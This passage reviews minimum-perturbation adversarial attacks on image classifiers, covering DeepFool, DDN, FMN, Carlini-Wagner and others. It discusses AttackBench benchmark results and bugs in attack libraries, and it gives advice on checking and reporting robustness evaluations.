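The augmented Lagrangian attack of Rony and colleagues also adds a penalty to the distance, but it changes the penalty's weight at every iteration. The penalty acts on the negated Difference of Logits Ratio, which drops below zero once the network gives a wrong label. If the attack has found no adversarial example by a regular checkpoint, and this value has not fallen by about 5% since the last checkpoint, the attack makes the penalty steeper. Because the distance is a separate term, it can be any differentiable measure. Rony and colleagues ran the attack with LPIPS, which compares images through the internal features of another network, and with CIEDE2000, a formula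 for how different two colours look to a person.

### Attacks that step to a linear border

DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current image. With *y* as the correct class, it repeats these steps until the label changes:

1. For each wrong class *i*, compute the gap $Z_y - Z_i$ and the gradient difference $w_i = \nabla Z_i - \nabla Z_y$.
2. Estimate the distance to the border with class *i* as $(Z_y - Z_i)/\|w_i\|_2$.
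3. Move to the nearest of these borders, which means adding $(Z_y - Z_i)\,w_i/\|w_i\|_2^2$ for the nearest class.

DeepFool reaches the closest adversarial example in one step on a linear network. On a nonlinear network, it stops at the first misclassified image it finds and does not then move that image closer to the original. This explains why its perturbations were up to five times as large as those of the Carlini-Wagner attack in the 2017 tests.

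Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) attack uses the same linear estimate of the decision boundary but keeps searching after it finds an adversarial example. At each iteration it projects both the current image and the original onto the nearest estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, which pulls the search towards the original. After each success it also moves part of the way back to the original image.

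*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) introduces MarginAttack, which alternates two moves. A restoration move steps to a linear approximation of the decision border, much as DeepFool does. A projection move then steps back towards the original image in a direction that keeps the margin roughly constant. The first ten restoration moves try each candidate class and take the shortest step, because the class with the highest logit may not have the closest border. The last 20 moves are all restoration moves, so the run ends on a misclassified image. Zhang and colleagues prove that the attack converges to a locally closest adversarial example if it starts near one and the border does not curve too sharply there.

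### Attacks that adjust a radius

Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN, by Rony and colleagues, keeps the perturbation on a sphere around the original image and changes the radius of the sphere:

1. Compute the gradient of cross-entropy, rescale it to a fixed length and add it to the perturbation.
2. Multiply the radius by $1 + \gamma$ if the current image still has its correct label, and by $1 - \gamma$ if it does not.
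3. Rescale the perturbation to the new radius and clip the pixels to their valid range.

The attack returns the closest adversarial image it finds. Rescaling the gradient makes cross-entropy a reasonable loss here, unless the gradient has rounded to zero.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended DDN's approach to $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ with an attack called FMN. FMN follows the gradient of the logit margin, which saturates less than cross-entropy. Until it finds an adversarial example, it sets the radius to the current distance plus the margin divided by the size of the margin's gradient. After that, it grows or shrinks the radius by a fraction that decays over the run. FMN also lets the perturbation be smaller than the radius, whereas DDN always scales it to the full radius, which works badly when only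 a few pixels should change.

### Walking along the border

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already puts in another class, such as a test image of that class, rather than from the original. It uses ten steps of binary search to find a point on the decision boundary between that image and the original. At each iteration, it estimates the direction of the boundary from the margin's gradient, then solves a small optimisation problem to find the step that ends closest to the original while staying on the boundary and within a set radius. Each norm needs its own solver.

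| Attack | Loss | What controls the distance | Search over *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Logit margin | Penalty with a fixed weight | Yes |
| Elastic-net | Logit margin | The same penalty plus an $L_1$ term | Yes |
| Augmented Lagrangian | Rescaled margin | Penalty with a changing weight | No |
| DeepFool | Gap to each class | Length of the step to the linear border | No |
| FAB | Gap to each class | Projection of the original onto the border | No |
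| MarginAttack | Logit margin | Steps back along the border | No |
| DDN | Cross-entropy | Radius | No |
| FMN | Logit margin | Radius | No |
| Brendel-Bethge | Logit margin | Shortest path along the border | No |

### One image, two searches

Take an image on a hardened network whose margin starts at 3 and falls by only 0.5 per unit of distance, so the border is at distance 6. With squared distance, the smallest *c* that works is 2 × 3/0.5² = 24. The default search over *c* goes as follows:

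| Run | *c* | Distance reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.001 to 1 | at most 0.25 | fails |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | fails |
| 6 | 100 | 6 | succeeds |
| 7 | 55 | 6 | succeeds |
| 8 | 32.5 | 6 | succeeds |
| 9 | 21.25 | 5.31 | fails |

If Adam works directly on the distance with a learning rate of 0.01, each successful run takes at least 600 iterations, and all nine runs together take at least 2,600.

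DDN starts with a radius of 1. With $\gamma$ = 0.05 its radius changes like this:

| Iteration | Radius | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 2.475 | fails |
| 36 | 5.792 | 0.104 | fails |
| 37 | 6.081 | −0.041 | succeeds |
| 38 | 5.777 | 0.111 | fails |
| 39 | 6.066 | −0.033 | succeeds |
| 47 | 6.006 | −0.003 | succeeds |

Shrinking the radius once and then growing it once multiplies it by 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, so the successful radii decrease slowly towards the border. After 47 gradient computations, the distance is within 0.1% of the minimum. FMN would estimate the radius correctly on its first iteration, since 3/0.5 = 6.

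The example favors the radius methods because only one direction is possible. On a real image the attack also has to find the direction, and shrinking the radius too early can leave it with a poor one. The example also favors the penalty search, because every successful run ends exactly on the border. A higher learning rate would shorten the penalty search's runs, but it would still need nine runs.

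### Distances for the same work

Zhang and colleagues varied how many values of *c* the Carlini-Wagner attack used, with 2,000 iterations per value. The table gives the share of images for which each attack caused a misclassification within a given $L_2$ distance, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Attack | MNIST, runs × iterations | Within 1.41 | ImageNet, runs × iterations | Within 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
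| DeepFool | 1 × 200 | 44.9% | 1 × 200 | 79.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 3 values of *c* | 3 × 2,000 | 62.7% | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner, 5 values | 5 × 2,000 | 63.1% | 5 × 2,000 | 85.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner, 10 values | 10 × 2,000 | 63.2% | – | – |
| MarginAttack | 10 × 200 | 66.3% | 1 × 200 | 89.4% |

Trying ten values of *c* instead of three added only half a percentage point on this undefended MNIST network. MarginAttack's ten runs on MNIST started from random points, which may explain its lead there, but it also led by 3.8 points on ImageNet with a single run.

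With both attacks set to 200 iterations per run, the Carlini-Wagner attack took 872 seconds on a batch of 100 ImageNet images, using five values of *c*, while MarginAttack took 249 seconds. The Carlini-Wagner attack would be slower at the 2,000 iterations used to measure success rates, unless many runs stopped early.

Rony and colleagues report that DDN needed about 100 times fewer iterations than the Carlini-Wagner attack to find perturbations of comparable size, and that it did better in untargeted attacks. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took less than 10 minutes and the full Carlini-Wagner search took over 35 hours. DDN is fast enough to generate examples during training. An MNIST network trained on DDN examples kept 87.2% accuracy against perturbations within an $L_2$ distance of 1.5, compared with 67.3% for Mądry's adversarial training.

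Pintor and colleagues compared five attacks on 1,000 test images per network, allowing each attack at most 1,000 forward passes per image. They gave the Carlini-Wagner attack nine values of *c* and up to 250 iterations for each, so only four full-length runs fit within the limit. The table lists the median untargeted $L_2$ distance. The last two columns give the number of passes that the Carlini-Wagner attack and FMN needed to come within 10% of their own final distance.

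| Network | Carlini-Wagner | DDN | FAB | Brendel-Bethge | FMN | Passes, Carlini-Wagner | Passes, FMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 110 | 16 |
| MNIST, trained against $L_\infty$ | 4.22 | 1.71 | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 799 | 94 |
| MNIST, certified training | fails | 0.79 | 2.97 | 1.61 | 0.94 | – | 190 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against $L_\infty$ | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 67 | 28 |
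| CIFAR-10, trained against $L_2$ | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 33 | 7 |

On the ordinary MNIST network and the two CIFAR-10 networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack was at most 10% behind the best rival. On the MNIST network trained against $L_\infty$ changes, its median perturbation was more than three times as large as FMN's, and on the certified network it failed on more than half the images. Pintor and colleagues suggest that such networks have noisy gradients and flat regions around clean images. A search that starts at the clean image with a small *c* has trouble leaving such a region.

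Each figure is the best of many runs per image, with different settings or starting points, and the 1,000 passes cover only one of those runs. When Pintor and colleagues chose one setting for the whole test set, the Carlini-Wagner median on the first CIFAR-10 network rose to 0.86, while DDN's was 0.66 and FMN's 0.67. The Carlini-Wagner attack therefore depends more on tuning than one would guess from its best results. A pass on that network took roughly 25 milliseconds with each of these three attacks and 84 with FAB, which computes a gradient for every class.

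### AttackBench

Each of these comparisons comes from the inventors of a rival attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 attacks under one set of rules, using 102 implementations from six public libraries and the attacks' original code. But members of the same team invented several of the attacks, including DDN, FMN and the augmented Lagrangian attack. The paper reports 815 comparisons, but the runs it lists add up to 650.

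The test used nine networks. The five for CIFAR-10 were an undefended network, one with a certified defence, one trained to resist unseen kinds of attack, one whose defence hides its gradients, and one trained adversarially with extra data augmentation. The four for ImageNet were an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks. Cinà and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 5,000 ImageNet images.

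Each attack was limited to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary iterations. A wrapper around the network counted the passes. Once an attack reached the limit, the wrapper returned the correct label and a zero gradient, and kept the best adversarial example found so far. Attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as Auto-PGD, searched for the smallest epsilon that worked in ten steps within the same limit.

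The score, called optimality, compares an attack's distances with the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for each image. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the distance at which the combined attacks have broken every image. The definition uses areas under curves of robust accuracy, but it reduces to a sum over the correctly classified images:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\sum_i (\varepsilon_0 - d_i)^+}{\sum_i (\varepsilon_0 - d_i^*)^+}$$

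Here $d_i$ is the attack's distance for image *i*, and $d_i^*$ is the smallest known distance for that image. A score of 1 means the attack matched the smallest known distance on every image, and 0 means it found nothing closer than $\varepsilon_0$.

Suppose the best distances for three images are 0.5, 1 and 2, and an attack finds 0.6, 1.2 and 2.5. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 2 and the score is 2.2/2.5, or 88%. If a fourth image has a best distance of 10 and the attack matches it, $\varepsilon_0$ rises to 10 and the score becomes 25.7/26.5, or 97%, even though its errors on the other three images are unchanged. One very robust image can therefore make every attack look close to optimal. The scores can be used to rank attacks on the same network, but a score of 97% does not mean that the distances are 3% too large.

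The table gives the $L_2$ scores on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The ranks are positions among all 42 $L_2$ implementations, ordered by the mean of their five scores.

| Attack (library) | Undefended | Certified | Unseen attacks | Hidden gradients | Extra data | Mean | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 | 2, tied |
| FMN (AdvLib) | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 | 7 |
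| Carlini-Wagner (AdvLib) | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 | 15 |
| Carlini-Wagner (Foolbox) | 95.8 | 58.3 | 77.0 | 67.3 | 94.4 | 78.6 | 17 |
| Carlini-Wagner (CleverHans) | 95.5 | 44.0 | 95.2 | 61.2 | 95.5 | 78.3 | 18 |
| Augmented Lagrangian (AdvLib) | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 | 21 |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 | 23 |
| Carlini-Wagner (ART) | 84.8 | 46.6 | 88.6 | 58.0 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 26 |
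| Carlini-Wagner (TorchAttacks) | 65.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 | 69.3 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 27 |
| DeepFool (original) | 67.2 | 58.0 | 27.1 | 1.2 | 50.0 | 40.7 | 34 |
| Brendel-Bethge (Foolbox) | 26.5 | 40.9 | 78.5 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 30.9 | 41 |

The best three Carlini-Wagner implementations came within four points of the top score on the undefended network and the one trained with extra data. Most of their shortfall was on the certified network. On the hidden-gradient network, FAB and DeepFool, which depend on a linear estimate of the decision boundary, failed almost completely, but the Carlini-Wagner attack still scored 58% to 79%.

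The Brendel-Bethge scores are weak evidence of how well the attack's walk along the border works. On the undefended network, the attack averaged 634 forward passes and no backward passes and succeeded on only 5.4% of images, so it had hardly started that stage.

Cinà and colleagues shortened the Carlini-Wagner attack to fit the limit. Most implementations allow 10,000 iterations for each value of *c*, but here the whole search had to share about 1,000. The ranks therefore measure the attack on a small budget, and a full search could do considerably better. Repeated runs explain only part of its disadvantage, because the original Auto-PGD also divided its budget, among ten values of epsilon, and still tied with DDN on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the top attacks rescale or project the gradient and reduce their step size as they go, and the default Carlini-Wagner attack does neither.

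The $L_\infty$ results were worse. The two Carlini-Wagner implementations averaged 63.0% and 62.4%, about the same as the 62.9% for the single-step fast gradient sign method with a search over epsilon. The best attack, a targeted form of Auto-PGD, averaged 97.6%. On the network trained against unseen attacks, AdvLib's Carlini-Wagner implementation eventually changed every label, but at distances so large that it scored 0.6%. AttackBench did not test the $L_0$ attack.

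The elastic-net attack ranked fifth among the $L_1$ attacks on both datasets, with a mean of 70% on CIFAR-10 and 90.7% on ImageNet. PDPGD led on CIFAR-10 with 93.2%. It is a primal-dual attack, meaning it updates the penalty weight along with the perturbation.

### Differences between libraries

Implementations of the same attack can differ in strength, as the five Carlini-Wagner rows show. ART computes the gradients of the two logits separately, which takes two backward passes when one would be enough. On the undefended network, it had time for only about 475 iterations, while AdvLib ran 999. TorchAttacks stopped after 201 forward passes on average on the same network.

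Auto-PGD varied even more. In $L_1$ on CIFAR-10, it scored 90.9% in its original code and 25.6% in ART. ART uses five random starts by default instead of the original's one, so it runs out of passes before it can try smaller distances. On ImageNet, the original code did worse, scoring 36.2% in $L_2$ against 95.9% for AdvLib. The original uses cross-entropy as its default loss, while AdvLib uses the Difference of Logits Ratio.

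Rounding can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. AdvLib has two versions of DDN, one labelled NQ, presumably for "no quantisation". On the network trained against unseen attacks, the NQ version scored 98.0% and the other scored 82.4%.

Cinà and colleagues also found implementations that crash. For example, the original Brendel-Bethge program stops if any image in a batch lacks a misclassified starting point, and Foolbox's $L_0$ version of FMN fails during the projection. The abstract of the published version, *AttackBench* (2025), recommends testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

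### Ensembles in 2025 and 2026

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench to help evaluators choose a reliable attack. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) combines several attacks and keeps the smallest distance for each image. Its pool has seven minimum-perturbation attacks, including DDN, FMN and the augmented Lagrangian attack, but not the Carlini-Wagner attack. One of the seven is a new adaptation of Auto-PGD that changes its radius during the run, much as FMN does, so it needs no search over epsilon.

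Scionis and colleagues used a greedy procedure to divide a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes per image among the attacks. At each step, the procedure gives more passes to the attack that raises the average optimality score most per added pass. They chose the division on 17 defended networks and tested it on 13 others.

For $L_2$, the procedure divided 12,000 passes among three attacks, with 6,100 going to PDGD (another primal-dual attack), 3,000 to the augmented Lagrangian attack and 2,900 to the new form of Auto-PGD. DDN received none, although it had tied for second among the 42 implementations in AttackBench. These results are compatible because the procedure favors attacks that do well on images where the others do badly. The augmented Lagrangian attack failed badly on two of AttackBench's networks, so it is a weak choice on its own, but it is valuable alongside attacks that work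 on those networks.

At the usual $L_2$ budgets, the ensemble lowered robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 test networks, even with 4,000 passes. With 12,000 passes, the average improvement over AutoAttack was 1.5 points. The largest improvement was on an ImageNet network, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the ensemble left 15.5%, although AutoAttack used only about 2,200 passes per image there. For $L_\infty$, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average.

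The ensemble also measures accuracy at every epsilon from one set of runs, which is useful because the ranking of defences depends on epsilon. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at a range of $L_2$ budgets, 17 moved by at least five places. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so the ensemble cannot accurately evaluate a defence that hides its gradients.

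### Who can still use the original attack

The Carlini-Wagner attack is not a good first choice for testing a new defence on a limited compute budget. In $L_2$, DDN and FMN usually find smaller perturbations with a single run of up to 1,000 iterations. In $L_\infty$, the Carlini-Wagner attack is a poor choice at any budget in AttackBench's results. The attack is also too slow for generating examples during training.

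The original attack is still reasonable for comparing a network with older published results, which often report Carlini-Wagner distances. The comparison is fair only if both evaluations use the same number of iterations and values of *c*, and preferably the same code. The attack is also useful after DDN or FMN if computing time remains, because keeping the smaller distance for each image can only tighten the upper bound on the minimum perturbation. The strongest versions in AttackBench are from AdvLib, Foolbox and CleverHans.

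The attack also suits anyone who needs a confident misclassification, because kappa sets how far the target class must lead. DDN and FMN look for images at the border. MarginAttack has an offset that can do the same as kappa, although in the original paper it serves only to push the image just over the border. The penalty formulation also works with unusual distance measures, as long as they are differentiable, but so does the augmented Lagrangian attack, which does not need a search over *c*.

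## Checking a run and reading its result

A badly configured Carlini-Wagner attack usually runs to the end and returns a distance. Since that distance is an upper bound on the true minimum, most mistakes make the network look more robust than it is. Mistakes in averaging can make it look less robust than it is.

### Settings that leave the distance too large

A fixed *c* fails on every image that needs a larger one. The hardened image in the earlier example needs a *c* of 24, so with *c* = 1 the attack stops far short of the border. The sign of this failure is a success rate below 100% when there is no limit on distance. If the rate is 100%, the evaluator can rerun the attack with *c* ten times smaller and ten times larger to see whether either run finds closer examples.

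A fixed *c* also distorts comparisons between networks. The attack needs a smaller *c* when the logits are larger, so the same value may be more than enough for one network and too small for another. Searching over *c* avoids this only if the range is wide enough. If the best *c* for many images is the largest or smallest value tried, the range was too narrow.

To check that an attack ran for enough iterations, Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number and confirming that the success rate does not rise. For a minimum-perturbation attack, the median distance is the better comparison, because the success rate should already be 100%. They write that fixed-budget attacks at an $L_\infty$ epsilon of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but that one evaluation needed a million. They see little reason to stop at 100, because few realistic attackers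 could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

Early stopping can cut a run short without any change in the settings. The program in *l2 attack*, a reused copy of Carlini's code, checks the loss after every tenth of the iterations and ends the run if the loss has fallen by less than 0.01% since the last check. The checks are 1,000 iterations apart in a run of 10,000, which is reasonable, but only ten apart in a run of 100. If the image has only pure black and pure white pixels, the tanh curve is so flat at the start that ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 change each pixel by less than a ten-millionth. The loss hardly moves, so the program stops early at every *c*. A count of gradient evaluations far below what the settings allow suggests that this has happened, and rerunning with early stopping switched off tests for it.

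### Kappa on networks with different logits

Kappa is measured in logits, so a kappa of 5 is a demanding margin on Carlini and Wagner's ordinary MNIST network but a negligible one on the distilled network, whose logits are far larger. If a paper attacks both with kappa = 5 and compares the distances, the distilled network will look weaker than it should, because the attack can reach that margin more easily there.

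For comparing distances, kappa should be 0 or a tiny value that only breaks ties. If the evaluator needs confident examples from both networks, kappa can be a fixed fraction of each network's median lead on clean images. A transfer test doesn't need this scaling if all the examples come from the same source network.

### The highest other logit in published code

Computing the logit margin requires the highest logit among all classes except the target. Carlini's $L_0$ program lowers the target's entry to −10,000 before taking the maximum, which gives the correct result unless all the other logits are below −10,000.

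The current code of Torchattacks, a library of attacks for the PyTorch framework, multiplies the target's entry by zero and then takes the maximum. If all the other logits are negative, the result is that zero. The code reads the target's own logit in a similar way, by multiplying all the other entries by zero, so a negative logit there also becomes zero. In an untargeted attack, the correct class takes the target's place in both calculations. Two lines expose both errors:

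```python
attack = torchattacks.CW(torch.nn.Linear(3, 3))
print(attack.f(torch.tensor([[-1., -2., -3.]]), torch.tensor([0])))
```

The correct class has a logit of −1 and its nearest rival −2, so the margin should be 1. The code returns 0 with a gradient of zero, so the attack returns the image unchanged.

A more general test, which works on any library, is to subtract 100 from every logit. This changes no prediction, so it should not change the distances either. With Torchattacks, it would normally make every logit negative and stop the attack completely.

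MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* (2019), part of a security toolbox for Huawei's machine-learning framework, has a helper function that subtracts a fixed value from the target's logit and returns the class with the highest result. The default value is 1. That is enough for probabilities, which never differ by more than 1, but not for logits. If `pick` stands for the helper, `_best_logits_of_other_class`, the test is:

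```python
print(pick(np.array([[0.2, 0.3, 5.0]]), np.array([2])))
print(pick(np.array([[0.2, 0.3, 5.0]]), np.array([2]), value=np.inf))
```

The first line prints class 2, the target, because 5 − 1 is still the highest value. The second prints class 1, which is correct. The error doesn't affect the attack in the same file, which calls the helper with an infinite value. It affects only someone who reuses the helper with its default.

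### Other faults in the same two libraries

The example in MindSpore's documentation is more likely to mislead users, because it runs the attack on a network that ends in a softmax, although the loss function expects logits. Anyone who copies this pattern for a real classifier minimises a difference of probabilities instead of logits. Unlike Carlini's $L_0$ program, MindSpore's program does not check for this.

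The Torchattacks version of the attack cannot change a pixel that is exactly black or white. It computes the starting value of *w* without first shrinking the pixel range, so *w* is infinite for these pixels and its gradient is zero. On MNIST, where most pixels are black, the attack can alter only the grey and near-white ones. An evaluator can check for this by counting how many pixels that started at 0 or 1 have changed.

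Its default settings are also weak for measuring a minimum distance. It fixes *c* at 1 instead of searching for a value, and it runs at most 50 iterations. Every five iterations it compares the batch's total loss with the total at the previous check. If the total has risen, it stops and returns all the images, including any that were still improving.

MindSpore's attack does search over *c*, but by default it returns as soon as it has fooled every image in the batch at least once. Until then, it keeps looking for smaller perturbations for the images it has already fooled, so an image's distance depends on which other images are in the batch. You can check either library by attacking a few images one at a time and comparing the distances with those from the batch.

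MindSpore's attack has another fault when the `fast` option is off. The program records that the attack on an image has succeeded and never clears the record when it moves to a new *c*. Every later run then counts as a success, so the search keeps lowering *c*. In the earlier example with a threshold of 0.25, it would try 0.01, 0.1, 1, 0.55, 0.325 and 0.2125. The last value fails, but the program would next try 0.156 and continue down towards 0.1, even though no run below 0.25 can succeed.

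Neither library's success check uses kappa. Both libraries keep the closest misclassified image, so a run with kappa = 10 can return images whose lead is close to zero. Anyone who needs confident examples should measure the lead on the returned images.

### Failures hidden in an average

Both libraries return the original image when the attack fails. If a script averages the distances of all returned images, it counts each failure as a distance of zero, the value for the least robust image possible. Leaving failures out is also misleading, because the average then includes only the images that were easier to attack.

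Suppose two attacks run on the same five images, all of which the model classifies correctly. The first finds adversarial examples at distances of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 and fails on the other two images. The second finds the same three and also succeeds on the other two, at 2.0 and 3.5.

| Summary | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | 0.63 | 1.48 |
| Mean with failures counted as zero | 0.38 | 1.48 |
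| Median with failures counted as infinite | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success at unlimited distance | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy left at a distance of 1 | 40% | 40% |

The second attack is at least as good on every image, yet both means favour the first. The median gives a fair comparison here, and it stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half the images. A mean distance reported with a success rate below 100% is suspect, especially if the paper uses that mean to rank attacks or defences.

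### Tests that expose a failed attack

A success rate below 100% at unlimited distance is the clearest sign of a faulty attack. In the AttackBench results of Cinà and colleagues, the Carlini-Wagner implementations in Foolbox, AdvLib and CleverHans succeeded on at least 99.2% of images on the CIFAR-10 network trained with extra data, while TorchAttacks reached 72.9% and ART 61.2%. All five reached at least 99.5% on the undefended network, so trying the attack there first would not have revealed the problem.

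Some results are impossible for any defence. An attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at an $L_\infty$ epsilon of 0.5. On MNIST, the median $L_2$ distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so a median adversarial distance above 9 means the attack failed.

A direct attack should also do at least as well as one that knows less about the network. To check this, the evaluator can run a transfer test from an undefended network, preferably one with the same design trained on the same data. Images that transfer well usually lie farther from the originals, so the evaluator should compare distances image by image and not just success rates. If a transferred image fools the defended network at a distance of 1.2 and the direct attack found nothing closer than 2, the direct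 attack failed on that image. Moving the transferred image back towards the original until the label is about to change gives a stricter comparison.

Attacks that use no gradients should also do worse than the direct attack. If they do better on more than a few images, the defence is probably masking its gradients. RobustBench marks an evaluation as potentially flawed when Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, gives a lower robust accuracy than the gradient-based parts.

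Passing these tests does not prove the attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues call their own checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that it is not enough to use default settings, which researchers tuned against older defences. The evaluator still has to ask why a defence might stop this particular attack and adapt the attack to that defence.

### Six automatic indicators

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns much of this advice into automated checks that apply to any gradient-based attack.

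| Indicator | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Replace the faulty component when computing gradients, or use the logits |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image differs from the loss at the image by 10% or more on average | Average the loss over random noise |
| Silent success | The last image is not adversarial, but an earlier one was | Keep the best image |
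| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten iterations account for at least 1% of the total fall in the loss | More iterations or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a stand-in network but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails with no limit on distance | Change the loss |

The PGD programs in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks all returned the last image even if an earlier one had succeeded, so a successful attack could be recorded as a failure.

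Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on seven defences, six of which they chose because earlier work had shown that the original evaluations were wrong. They repaired each evaluation according to the indicators it triggered and measured robust accuracy on 100 images. They also ran Auto-PGD without repairs.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, rescaled margin | Repaired attack |
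|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector of adversarial inputs | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression (attacked by transfer) | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

The fixes were often simple. The new attack on distillation used the logits and skipped the softmax, and the one on ensemble diversity took 100 steps instead of 10. The table also supports running attacks with more than one loss, since cross-entropy failed on distillation and the rescaled margin failed on the detector.

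But the sixth indicator gives false alarms. With Auto-PGD it fired on all six of the more recent defences that Pintor and colleagues examined, and they judged all six evaluations unreliable. One was the network trained with unlabelled data, on which the two losses left 59% and 55% accuracy. Its best known robust accuracy on the full test set is 59.53%, so later attacks have found no large error in that evaluation. A search can go wrong at large distances and still work well within a small budget. The alarm is more credible for the defence on which all ten unconstrained attacks failed, because that defence kept 90% accuracy at an epsilon of 8/255, far above the best entry on RobustBench.

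### Reporting the result

The most useful result is a curve of robust accuracy against distance, which a minimum-perturbation attack provides with no extra computation. A success rate at one epsilon may not reveal that an attack fails at larger distances, and a median describes only the middle of the distribution. *Evaluating the Evaluators* recommends whole curves for this reason, but advises against comparing the areas under them across networks because the area also depends on clean accuracy.

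The curve should extend until accuracy reaches zero. The report should also give the median distance, with failures counted as infinite, and the success rate at unlimited distance. It should state whether images the network already misclassifies are included.

Iteration counts are a poor measure of an attack's computation. An attack with 1,000 iterations, nine values of *c* and nine target classes computes up to 81,000 gradients per image, so reporting "1,000 iterations" understates the work by a factor of up to 81. AttackBench avoids this ambiguity by counting forward and backward passes.

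A reader who wants to repeat the run also needs:

- the distance measure, the pixel range and whether the images were rounded to whole values;
- the choice of target classes;
- the starting value and range of *c*, the number of search steps, the iterations, the learning rate and kappa;
- the number and type of random starts;
- the library and its version, together with the attacked network.

When several attacks run on the same network, the report should summarise the smallest distance that any of them found for each image. Two attacks that each leave 60% accuracy may succeed on entirely different images, and then the true robust accuracy is at most 20%. This works only if every attack runs on the same images. AttackBench identifies each image by a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its pixels, so that later evaluators can check that they have the same images.
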